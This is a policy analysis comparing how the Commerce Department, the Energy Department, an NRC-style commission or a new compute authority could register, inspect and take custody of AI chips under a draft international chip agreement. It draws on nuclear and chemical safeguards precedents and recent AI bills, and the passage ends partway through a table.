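The NRC has made more than 250 of its licensed facilities eligible for routine IAEA safeguards. The IAEA selected and inspected 13 of them between 1980 and 2005. Six were power reactors, five made low-enriched uranium fuel, and two were projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* gives the total as 12, without explaining the difference, and says the IAEA has selected none for inspection since 2010.

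Four licensed facilities report their stocks and flows of material to the IAEA without routine inspections, according to NRC figures from 2020. Rubenstone and colleagues, writing in 2024 or later, also count four commercial sites under limited safeguards. In April 2026 the NRC was renewing its permission to collect the information. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* puts the reporting burden at about ten respondents and 3,234 hours a year in total.

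The numbers are small because the inspections are largely voluntary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so the country has no duty to accept IAEA safeguards. The Arms Control Association describes its acceptance as a voluntary confidence-building measure, meant to persuade other countries that safeguards would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The IAEA tends to pick American sites that are involved in international trade or where it can improve methods for use elsewhere.

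The offer is voluntary for the government, but a company that the rules cover can't opt out, and obstructing an authorised visit carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. So the record is fair evidence that American agencies can place binding duties on private owners, bring in foreign inspectors and protect trade secrets during the inspectors' visits.

This record is much weaker evidence about how the model would handle many sites or inspections between countries that distrust each other. Thirteen sites in 25 years is about one new site every two years, and the IAEA had little reason to check whether the United States was diverting material to weapons, because the treaty lets it have them. China and the United States would inspect each other's data centres because each suspected the other of cheating.

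The Additional Protocol also lets the United States exclude activities "with direct national security significance". The Defense Department might reasonably ask for the same exclusion for chips. But an exclusion this broad could make the agreement worthless to both governments, because each would worry most about the clusters the other called military. The draft chip agreement requires states to declare and monitor chips even at sensitive sites.

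### Nobody licenses a data centre for its chips

The nuclear arrangement depends on a regulator that was in place before the international inspectors. When the IAEA agreement took effect in 1980, the NRC was already licensing reactors and fuel plants, a job it inherited when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It still learns about a new plant before construction, when a company applies for a licence to build one, and it then nominates the future plant for the list of eligible facilities. The other agencies check whether the plant has national security significance. State then sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress doesn't object, to the IAEA.

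A licensed plant can therefore respond quickly when the IAEA selects it. The government has 45 days to provide design information and must send the first inventory within 30 days of the end of the month. Both deadlines are well within the 120 days in the draft chip agreement, but they are realistic only because the plant already keeps detailed accounts of its material for the NRC.

No federal agency licenses data centres for the chips they contain. The Ohio company may have needed building permits and a power connection, but it didn't need a regulator's approval to fill its racks with H100s. The NRC's experience is a good argument for having a regulator in place before a treaty, but it doesn't show which agency should take responsibility for thousands of university clusters and rented halls at short notice.

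In the nuclear system, Commerce's BIS covers equipment makers, mines and research sites outside the NRC's jurisdiction, so safeguards can include places without a nuclear licence. These places supplement the licensed facilities, which hold most of the sensitive material. For chips, the sites with no other regulator would include almost every private cluster in the country. Dividing the work by site would therefore make Commerce the lead agency, with exceptions for Energy and Defense.

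Congress could instead create a licence for large clusters and choose which agency issues it. Given a few years, that might reproduce the conditions that make the NRC effective. It would not help much if the treaty came first, and an agency trying to issue thousands of licences in 120 days would probably approve most applications without reading them.

Chips would also change regulators far more often than nuclear plants do, because a reactor stays in one place under the same regulator. If a cluster were sent to a national laboratory, responsibility for it would pass from Commerce to Energy during the move, and the two agencies would have to agree on exactly when.

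### Putting Energy in charge

Congress could make the Energy Department the lead agency for all private sites instead of dividing them among regulators. The main reason is the department's experience guarding and moving nuclear material. The department and the NNSA hold most of the government's own nuclear material, and they match the protection to the material's type, quantity and attractiveness to a thief. Armed federal agents from the NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation move nuclear weapons and weapons-grade material by road. No other civilian department has comparable experience moving valuable and dangerous material between guarded sites.

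Some of this work already takes place under international inspection. Rubenstone and colleagues describe a government facility that stores nuclear material the military no longer needs. The United States has volunteered part of the stock for full IAEA safeguards, which include reports, seals or other containment measures, surveillance and inspections. The Energy Department now has to keep those safeguards in place as the material leaves storage for disposal. Surrendered chips would need almost the same treatment from storage to shredding, and the chemical weapons programme has no civilian equivalent.

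Two senators have proposed giving Energy other powers over AI. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would give Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

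That fine is 40 times the daily maximum for blocking a safeguards visit. At $25,000 a day, the company in Ohio could obstruct inspectors for 14 years before its fines matched the $128 million price of its chips, but at $1 million a day the fines would reach that amount in 128 days. Any agency that led consolidation would need penalties closer to Hawley's.

The bill says much less about hardware. Within 360 days, Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for continuously monitoring how people use AI hardware and cloud computing. The plan could recommend a new office or agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Energy could not order anyone to move chips. Its powers would apply to companies that develop or own advanced AI systems, so a cloud company that only rented out processors might not be covered.

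Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws on safety, jobs and local effects. To check compliance, the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. An agency looking for hidden clusters would need all three powers from its first day. The department could also make future permits conditional on obeying the law.

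A site would count as an AI data centre under S. 4214 if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had dense racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts would power more than 28,000 H100s, counting only the chips, while the draft chip agreement covers clusters of more than 16. The bill doesn't define "at scale", so it's unclear whether smaller clusters would count. The Energy Department's quarterly reports would have to cover water, noise, wages, emissions and much else, but not the number of chips. Sanders's bill would leave chip export controls with the Commerce Department, so even this bill would divide authority over hardware between two departments.

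Opponents of an Energy lead could point to the missing nuclear material, since a department that lost track of what it had lent to universities might do no better with the chips it took from them. Supporters could reply that those errors arose where Energy's responsibilities met the NRC's, a boundary that a single lead agency would remove. I find this reply only partly convincing, because Energy's internal records were fragmented too. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Materials Accounting Systems Modernization Initiative* (2002) found more than 50 separate tracking systems that were not fully integrated, within accounting work that cost about $217 million a year. Putting the department in sole charge would not by itself make its records reliable.

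Energy's custody experience is also mostly with government property on government land. It has no long record of taking working equipment from thousands of private owners, agreeing on a price and keeping their customers online. Its national laboratories use large numbers of advanced chips themselves, so a rival might suspect that Energy would use the chips in its care for its own research. Outside inspectors could check for that if the laboratories opened their own clusters to inspection on the same terms as everyone else.

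### The Ohio hall with one regulator

Under the site-based version, the company in Ohio first has to find out who its regulator is. The hall is a private building with no nuclear licence, so Commerce regulates it by default. BIS takes the declaration, hosts the inspectors and writes the rule on whether clusters of this size must move. It does not need State's approval, and the company has only one official to deal with. For the university's chips, this is simpler than the chemical weapons model.

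The Defense contract makes this less simple, because Defense could still claim part of the hall as its own location, as it could under the chemical weapons model. Defense might also invoke a national security exclusion like the one in the Additional Protocol, and Executive Order 13458 assigns nobody to decide whether the claim is too broad.

Suppose BIS decides that the chips must go to a larger facility, and the nearest one with spare power is a national laboratory. The Energy Department has to accept them, the register has to show the change, and somebody has to check 4,096 serial numbers before and after the move. Neither agency has a clear duty to pay the company if a tray of processors disappears between the two counts.

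If the Energy Department led outright, it could plan the whole move. With powers like those in S. 4214, it could subpoena the company's invoices and inspect the racks before they left. Its own agents could guard the trucks, and treaty inspectors could check seals at the laboratory, much as the IAEA does with surplus nuclear material. Congress would still have to give Energy the power to order the move and the money to compensate the company.

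The university would then want its chips running again within days. The officials who guard surplus nuclear material have rarely had to return anything to service that quickly, so the Energy Department would need its supercomputer staff to take over as soon as the trucks were unloaded.

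## The case for putting the Commerce Department in charge

The Commerce Department already has a role in both treaty systems. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts inspectors at private chemical plants and covers the nuclear-related sites that have no other regulator. Congress could build on this by making Commerce the lead agency for chip consolidation, responsible for every private cluster from registration to destruction. State could remain the national authority, but Commerce would no longer need State's approval for its rules.

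Commerce is the only department that does all three of the following: regulate advanced chips, handle treaty declarations and test AI models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards institute, does the testing. To judge whether a cluster breaks the treaty, officials have to know what the chips can do, what the owner declared and what the chips have been computing. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and CAISI disagreed about a cluster, the Commerce Secretary, who oversees both, could settle it.

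BIS also has a legal definition of an advanced chip, which the draft chip agreement leaves to an annex. Its control list gives each kind of restricted item a code, and chip makers use the codes to work out which products need an export licence. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a bill by five U.S. senators, cites four of these codes to define AI chips. A treaty annex could start from the same list.

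Commerce could also act before Congress passed anything. An owner who expects to lose control of valuable chips has a reason to ship them abroad before the deadline, and BIS can already require a licence for that shipment and refuse to grant one. Commerce can also write such rules quickly. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what exporters can sell to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

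### What export law allows

BIS's power over chips comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country. BIS decides which items need a licence, for which buyers and destinations, and on what conditions. It can demand records from exporters and check how foreign buyers use their purchases. Its agents can search and seize goods that someone is trying to export illegally.

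The penalties for illegal exports are heavy. A wilful offence can bring up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine can be as much as $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the company in Ohio illegally exported all 4,096 of its chips, the fine could reach $256 million. The maximum fine for obstructing a chemical weapons inspection is $25,000.

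None of this gives BIS general control over a chip that stays in the United States. The company could ordinarily sell its H100s to a buyer in Texas without a licence. Export law does cover some domestic activity, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. But that rule restricts the sharing of technical knowledge, and BIS could not use it to order the owner of a rack of chips to move it.

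BIS therefore has experience of about half the ten jobs in chip consolidation:

| Job | What BIS has done | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Export rules for chips, reporting rules for two treaties | Authority over chips inside the country |
| Find and register owners | Licence records, smuggling investigations | A register of American owners |
| Receive declarations | Chemical and nuclear-related filings | A secure system for updates every 90 days |
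| Host inspectors | Visits to private plants | Staff who know data centres |
| Move, guard and destroy chips | Nothing comparable | Transport, secure sites, guards and technicians |
| Pay owners | Nothing comparable | Money from Congress, and valuers |
| Punish evasion | Fines, seizures, loss of export privileges | Penalties for hiding chips at home |
| Speak to the treaty body | Technical support for State | Authority to speak for the government, if State gave up the role |

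The largest gap is BIS's inexperience with custody. Its agents may seize a shipment as evidence or to stop it from leaving the country, but the bureau has never had to hold other people's hardware on a national scale, let alone keep it running for customers.

### The office in S. 5616

Several recent proposals would give Commerce new authority over AI, though none would let the department take chips. Of these, S. 5616 has the most detailed plan for an office. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

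In a framework published that April, Romney, Reed, Moran and King considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body and a new agency, but didn't choose among them. The findings at the start of S. 5616 don't explain why they later chose Commerce. A likely reason is that BIS and the standards institute, two of the eight agencies they wanted the new office to work with, were already part of the department.

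The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office led by a new under secretary, whom the President would nominate and the Senate confirm. Each of the eight agencies, which also included Energy and the National Security Agency, would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay, and the bill authorised $50 million for its work. Borrowing staff from other agencies would be a sensible way to bring custody experience into Commerce.

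The office's strongest power was over the release of AI models. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to test whether the model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack. The under secretary could review the results for up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and any breach of the Act could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. But S. 5616 would have let the developer finish training the model, while the draft chip agreement prohibits training at a hundredth of that size.

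The bill's powers over hardware were much weaker. The owner of a data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report its location and the owner's name, but not how many chips it held. At 8-bit precision, that reporting threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, more than 3,000 times the draft agreement's threshold. Sellers of advanced chips would have had to check who their customers were and where they planned to use the chips, but only when the customer was foreign. An office with these powers would have known very little about anything smaller than the largest data centres.

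### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let Commerce intervene earlier. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The incident would also have to involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

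In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before completing that finding, and without warning if there was no time to give it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and no other federal body could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

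These orders would be a poor tool for consolidation. Each applies to one developer and its models, while a treaty would cover thousands of chip owners who might never train a large model. A government that had agreed to consolidate chips would also want to do so well before a disaster was imminent. And an order that lapses after 90 days would be poorly suited to moving a cluster permanently.

The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security to write rules, receive incident reports and license the independent organisations that assess the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly criticises the bill for mentioning this official in only a single line of the definitions. The contrast with S. 5616 is sharp. The Secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, and would have to consult that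 official about emergency orders but could ignore the advice.

The bill's future is uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page records its referral to two House committees that day. Trahan has since been rewriting it. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on subjects such as incident reporting. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but by 29 November Trahan had released only a summary.

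Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and are likely to press for rules on frontier models. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

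Commerce's role may well survive the rewriting, because competing proposals also give it the job. The AI developer Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress under which only Commerce could act to halt a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to do so. A substitute text for H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Two other bills turn to the Energy Department. The one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced would have Energy test advanced AI systems, and Senator Sanders's would have Energy inspect data centres. But more of the recent proposals favour Commerce, which is good evidence of what Congress might accept, though weaker evidence of which agency could guard a warehouse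 of chips.

### Tracking chips abroad

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, deals with the chips themselves and is much closer to becoming law. It would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The aim is to stop buyers from diverting chips to China. Supporters quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* argue that the bill would make smuggling harder.

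PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, describes two powers in the bill that would be useful for consolidation. Commerce could verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and could keep a record of each covered product's current location and user. Licensed exporters would have to supply the information. PRIA says the tracking requirement would take effect 180 days after the bill became law, and Commerce could later require further security mechanisms if an assessment showed they were worthwhile.

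The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill (Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker needed to approve its inclusion in the final package. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had not yet released that package and that both chambers still had to pass it, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

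Chip makers doubted that tracking would work. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column against the bill, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia has since weakened that argument. In the week of Scott's decision, it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for tracking processors' locations, which the American government could then audit. This suggests that a basic version is practical, though it doesn't prove that tracking can withstand a determined smuggler.

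Under the Act, Commerce would learn how to run a register of individual chips and deal with real owners, resales and missing units. But the register would cover only exports, so Commerce could end up with better records of American chips abroad than of those in the United States.

### Chips that stay at home

No candidate agency can order a private company to surrender its processors, so BIS's lack of that authority is a weak argument against a Commerce lead. The Energy Department lacks it too, and a new agency would start with no powers at all. Congress has also expanded BIS's authority inside the country before. The 1998 chemical weapons act gave the government a way to get warrants to inspect private American plants, and BIS has used the resulting system for more than 25 years.

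The reply works well for registration and inspection, where Congress could add domestic owners to systems that BIS already runs. It works less well for custody, because a statute could immediately give BIS the right to take chips, but BIS would need longer to acquire guarded buildings and spare electricity.

Commerce could get around some of this with outside help. It could pay large data centres to house chips from smaller clusters, and borrow guards from Energy or Defense while it trained its own. It has borrowed Defense escorts before, for chemical inspections, but it would need far more guards for this. It would also depend on departments it could not command unless Congress gave it authority over them.

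A lead agency with nowhere to put chips will tend to leave them where they are. The draft agreement recommends doing this at the largest sites, but at mid-sized clusters like the one in Ohio, the agency could leave chips in place for lack of space when the decision should depend on security.

Even Commerce, with its existing staff and forms, would need Congress to pass its law early, because the timetables in the bills are longer than the draft chip agreement's 120 days. S. 5616 allowed 180 days to set up its office and a year to write most of the rules, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first regulations.

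### Selling chips and policing them

Commerce also exists to help American companies sell their products, and AI chips are among the most valuable of them. The department runs President Trump's American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and software to allies. Consolidation would restrict who could keep chips and where, and would probably reduce sales. A Secretary who is also responsible for promoting chip exports might therefore be slow to approve strict rules.

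Congress has taken a technology away from Commerce before. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions, which moved them from Commerce's export rules to the State Department's stricter ones. Townhall's columnist, who voted for the change as a congressman, now considers it a mistake because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

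His example supports having a regulator that understands trade, but it only partly applies to a treaty. American satellite makers lost business to foreign companies that faced no such restriction. If a treaty made China consolidate its chips too, American companies would have less reason to fear losing customers to Chinese ones, and Commerce's tendency to protect sales could do more harm than good.

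A better defence is that presidents decide much of this policy whichever department carries it out. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped. An Energy Secretary would have answered to the same President. The White House can also tighten controls. According to Eastland, Commerce wrote its November rule on overseas data centres at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

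Moving consolidation elsewhere would therefore remove the conflict inside Commerce but not the President's. Congress could reduce the conflict inside Commerce by giving decisions about clusters to a Senate-confirmed under secretary, as S. 5616 did for AI models, and requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for overruling that official. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement would help little because it lets the Secretary disregard the under secretary.

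### Ohio under Commerce

Under its current powers, BIS could stop the company in Ohio from shipping its 4,096 H100s abroad, but could not make it declare them or move them to another site in the country. The three bills would change little. The hall has about 8% of the capacity at which S. 5616 would have required a report, and the Chip Security Act would not apply because the chips never left the country.

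The FRONTIER Act might apply if a customer used the whole hall to train one model. At half their 8-bit capacity, the chips would need about 285 days to pass 10^26 operations. If the Secretary then ordered the developer to stop, the order would also bind the cloud company if it knew about the order and kept helping. But the chips would stay in their racks, and another customer could rent them the next day.

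Suppose instead that Congress had made Commerce the lead agency and given it power over chips inside the United States. The company files its declaration with BIS, which checks the serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records. CAISI's staff help inspectors understand what the university has been running. BIS then decides whether the chips have to move, and as under the nuclear model, it does not have to wait for State to make that decision.

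The company may appeal. If Congress had copied the process in S. 5616, the Secretary would have 90 days to review the decision, three-quarters of the time the treaty allows. The Defense Department could also object, and the Secretary of Commerce has no authority over the Secretary of Defense. Commerce could settle the argument about the university's chips by itself, but it would still need an agreement, a clear statute or a White House decision for the machines that do defence work.

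If the chips had to be moved, BIS would probably look for a larger commercial data centre nearby and pay it to take them. BIS would have to hire a haulier, find guards and agree on who was liable for damage, all for the first time. If the government bought the chips instead, the $128 million price would be more than two and a half times the budget S. 5616 authorised for its new office.

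## The case for a new compute authority

Commerce would need new powers, money and buildings before it could take custody of any chips. Since these would be new anyway, Congress could give them to a new agency, a compute authority, instead.

Every existing candidate has other goals that could conflict with consolidation. Commerce wants American companies to sell chips, Energy's laboratories want to use them, and Defense is a customer of the company in Ohio. The head of a compute authority would have one task, to make sure every covered chip is at its registered location. If chips went missing, that official could not cite higher exports or a laboratory's completion of an important simulation as an excuse.

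A single agency would also remove some of the handovers at which chips could go missing, as some of the nuclear material that the Energy Department had lent out did. A compute authority would keep the register, run the trucks and guard the warehouse, so it would count the chips at both ends of a journey and be responsible for any shortfall.

Congress could write the authority's statute specifically for chip consolidation. The statute could define a covered cluster, set fines in proportion to the value of the chips, and create a fund to pay owners. These provisions are a reason to write a new statute, but Congress could also put them in a law for Commerce. The only reasons to create a new agency are its single mission and unified custody.

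Having one mission could also distort the authority's judgement. An agency that existed only to move and guard chips would have little reason to welcome remote monitoring if the technology matured. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the authority an expiry date, like the seven-year limit in Senator Hawley's bill on AI testing.

### Four possible forms

The authority could take at least four forms. A cabinet department would have a secretary equal in rank to the Secretary of Defense. A multi-member commission, such as the NRC, would make its main decisions by vote. A semi-autonomous agency would have its own head and staff but belong to a larger department, as the NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy. A small office could handle several treaties, as one does in Australia.

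The secretary of a new department could make decisions alone and argue with other departments as an equal, but a department is a large organization to build. A smaller agency would be easier to build, but its head would find it harder to overrule a cabinet member.

### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a new cabinet department. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until the new department had rules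 in place.

After the pause, a developer would have to submit a plan to the Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before releasing the system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It could order a system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

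An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. A similar board could help a compute authority decide when a new processor should count as an AI chip, but the authority would still need chip engineers on staff.

The penalties are much heavier than those for obstructing treaty inspectors. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business.

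These powers would reach chips only indirectly. Sanders and Casar don't mention chips in their summary, though it lists export controls among the policies that the United States should use to prevent superintelligence abroad. Tom's Guide reports that the government could take assets associated with a violation, which might include the processors a company used for an illegal training run. But forfeiture punishes lawbreakers, while consolidation would require thousands of law-abiding owners to declare their chips, and some to give up possession.

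The bill's computing threshold would also miss most of the clusters covered by the draft chip agreement. The House version generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a number the department's secretary would adjust each year. The draft agreement prohibits training above 10^24 operations. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its 8-bit capacity would take 20 years to reach 10^25, so a department that looked only for training runs of that size would have no reason to look for it.

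The bill's provisions for the start-up period are more useful for chips. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already in use. Developers would therefore want the department to open quickly. Prosecutors could enforce the criminal provisions in the meantime. A chip statute could work the same way by forbidding owners to sell or move covered chips until the authority was ready to register them.

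Finally, the department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Because the two departments would share the diplomacy, a chip statute modelled on this bill would still have to designate one of them as the national authority.

### The bills after the election

Neither version of the Act has become law. After the November elections, The Standard reported that S. 5493 was in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and H.R. 10538 was in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

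The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the bill long odds in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants its main measures at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, doubts that all Democrats would support a law with 20-year prison terms, and notes that Senate procedure would remain an obstacle even with a majority. President Trump could also veto the bill. Mandatory licensing before the release of new models is close to the centre of Sanders and Casar's proposal, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules it out.

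Some opponents, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. This objection would be much weaker if Congress were creating an agency to carry out a treaty that also bound China.

Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had proposed another department three months earlier, when she introduced H.R. 9323 on 15 June 2026. The bill went to the same House committee as Casar's, according to wtfvote.us' *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction. The bill will also lapse in January.

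As its name suggests, Rivas's department would cover more than AI. That might attract members of Congress who want a department for technology policy in general, but it would weaken the argument for a single mission. A secretary responsible for several technologies would have to choose among them when money was short, much as the Secretary of Commerce does now.

The G20, a forum of large economies, reportedly advised against AI-specific regulators in principles issued in September 2026. The principles do not bind governments, and general advice on regulating AI would have limited bearing on an agency that guarded surrendered hardware under a treaty. Opponents of a compute authority could still cite the advice.

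### Decisions by vote

A commission could run consolidation with more continuity than a department could. The NRC has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A new president therefore inherits most of the commission and can dismiss its members only as far as the courts allow. Owners might also accept a decision about their property more readily if commissioners from both parties had voted for it.

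Voting is a poor way to handle an emergency, however. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny recommended replacing the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commissioners, but his reorganisation plan of 1980 gave the chairman power to act for them in an emergency. The chairman of a compute commission would need the same power, because the draft agreement gives a state only 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

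Vacancies can also stop a commission from working. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission needs three members present to make decisions. From February to August 2017 it had too few, so it could not approve major gas pipelines. If a compute commission lost its quorum during the 120 days for consolidation, it might be unable to issue the rules that owners were waiting for. Congress could let the chair or senior staff act alone during a vacancy, but the more the commission relied on that power, the more it would resemble an agency with one head.

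### The NNSA's semi-autonomy

Congress created the NNSA in 1999 after security failures at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress wanted it to concentrate on nuclear weapons without interference from the rest of the Energy Department, so the law let the Secretary of Energy direct NNSA staff only through the NNSA's administrator and barred other department officials from giving them orders.

In 2014 a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, concluded that the experiment had failed. The panel found that the department and the NNSA had kept separate headquarters staffs, which duplicated each other's work and blurred responsibility. Officials elsewhere in the department could still slow the NNSA down through their control of rules and procedures,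 so the administrator was accountable for the mission without full control over how to carry it out.

The panel proposed bringing the NNSA back under the direct authority of the Secretary of Energy rather than making it fully independent. It thought more autonomy would cut the nuclear weapons programme off from the cabinet secretary whose support it needed. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the NNSA is still semi-autonomous.

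The panel's findings are strong evidence against putting a nominally independent compute authority inside the Commerce Department. If the department's lawyers and budget officials could delay its decisions, the authority would have the department's conflict over exports without the Secretary's full backing. Semi-autonomy could work better if Congress gave the authority its own lawyers, budget and hiring powers from the start, but Congress would then be building most of a separate agency.

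The findings also weaken the case for full independence. Consolidation would need trucks from Energy and access to sites that do defence work, and an agency head outside the cabinet might struggle to get either.

### One office for several treaties

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office is much smaller than any of these. It is part of the foreign affairs portfolio, and its director general has powers under separate laws on nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons and nuclear testing. The office issues permits, collects declarations and hosts inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW.

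In Washington, that work involves Commerce, State, the NRC, Energy and Defense. The Australian office can do it with a small staff because uranium and chemical plant inspections involve similar tasks. In both, officials have to check a declaration, protect the owner's secrets and decide whether an inspector's request is reasonable. An American version could combine the treaty staff of Commerce and State, add chip specialists, and begin with people who already know how to host an inspection.

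The existing programmes also involve so few inspections that their staff could help with chips when the treaty first took effect.

Australia is a limited test because it has no nuclear power stations and only one working reactor, which is used for research. More importantly, the safeguards office checks how others look after nuclear material but does not store it. An American treaty office could register the chips in Ohio and accompany the inspectors, but it would have to ask another department to move and guard the chips. That would bring back the handovers that a compute authority is supposed to remove.

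### How long a new agency takes

A government could put existing staff under a new secretary within the 120 days that the draft chip agreement allows. The United States did this when it created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the usual warning against building a new agency in a hurry. President George W. Bush proposed the department in June 2002 and signed the law creating it on 25 November. Most of its 22 component agencies, with roughly 170,000 employees, joined it 96 days later, on 1 March 2003.

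It took much longer to make DHS work as one organisation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003 and warned that even simpler mergers could take five to seven years. It kept the department's whole transformation on the list until 2013, when it narrowed the listing to management functions such as finance and information technology.

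A compute authority would be much smaller. BIS has several hundred employees, so even if the authority absorbed the whole bureau and some specialists from other departments, it would have far fewer offices and computer systems to combine. Ten years is therefore probably too pessimistic.

Two other American agencies started quickly under pressure:

| Agency | What it had to do | Time from the law |
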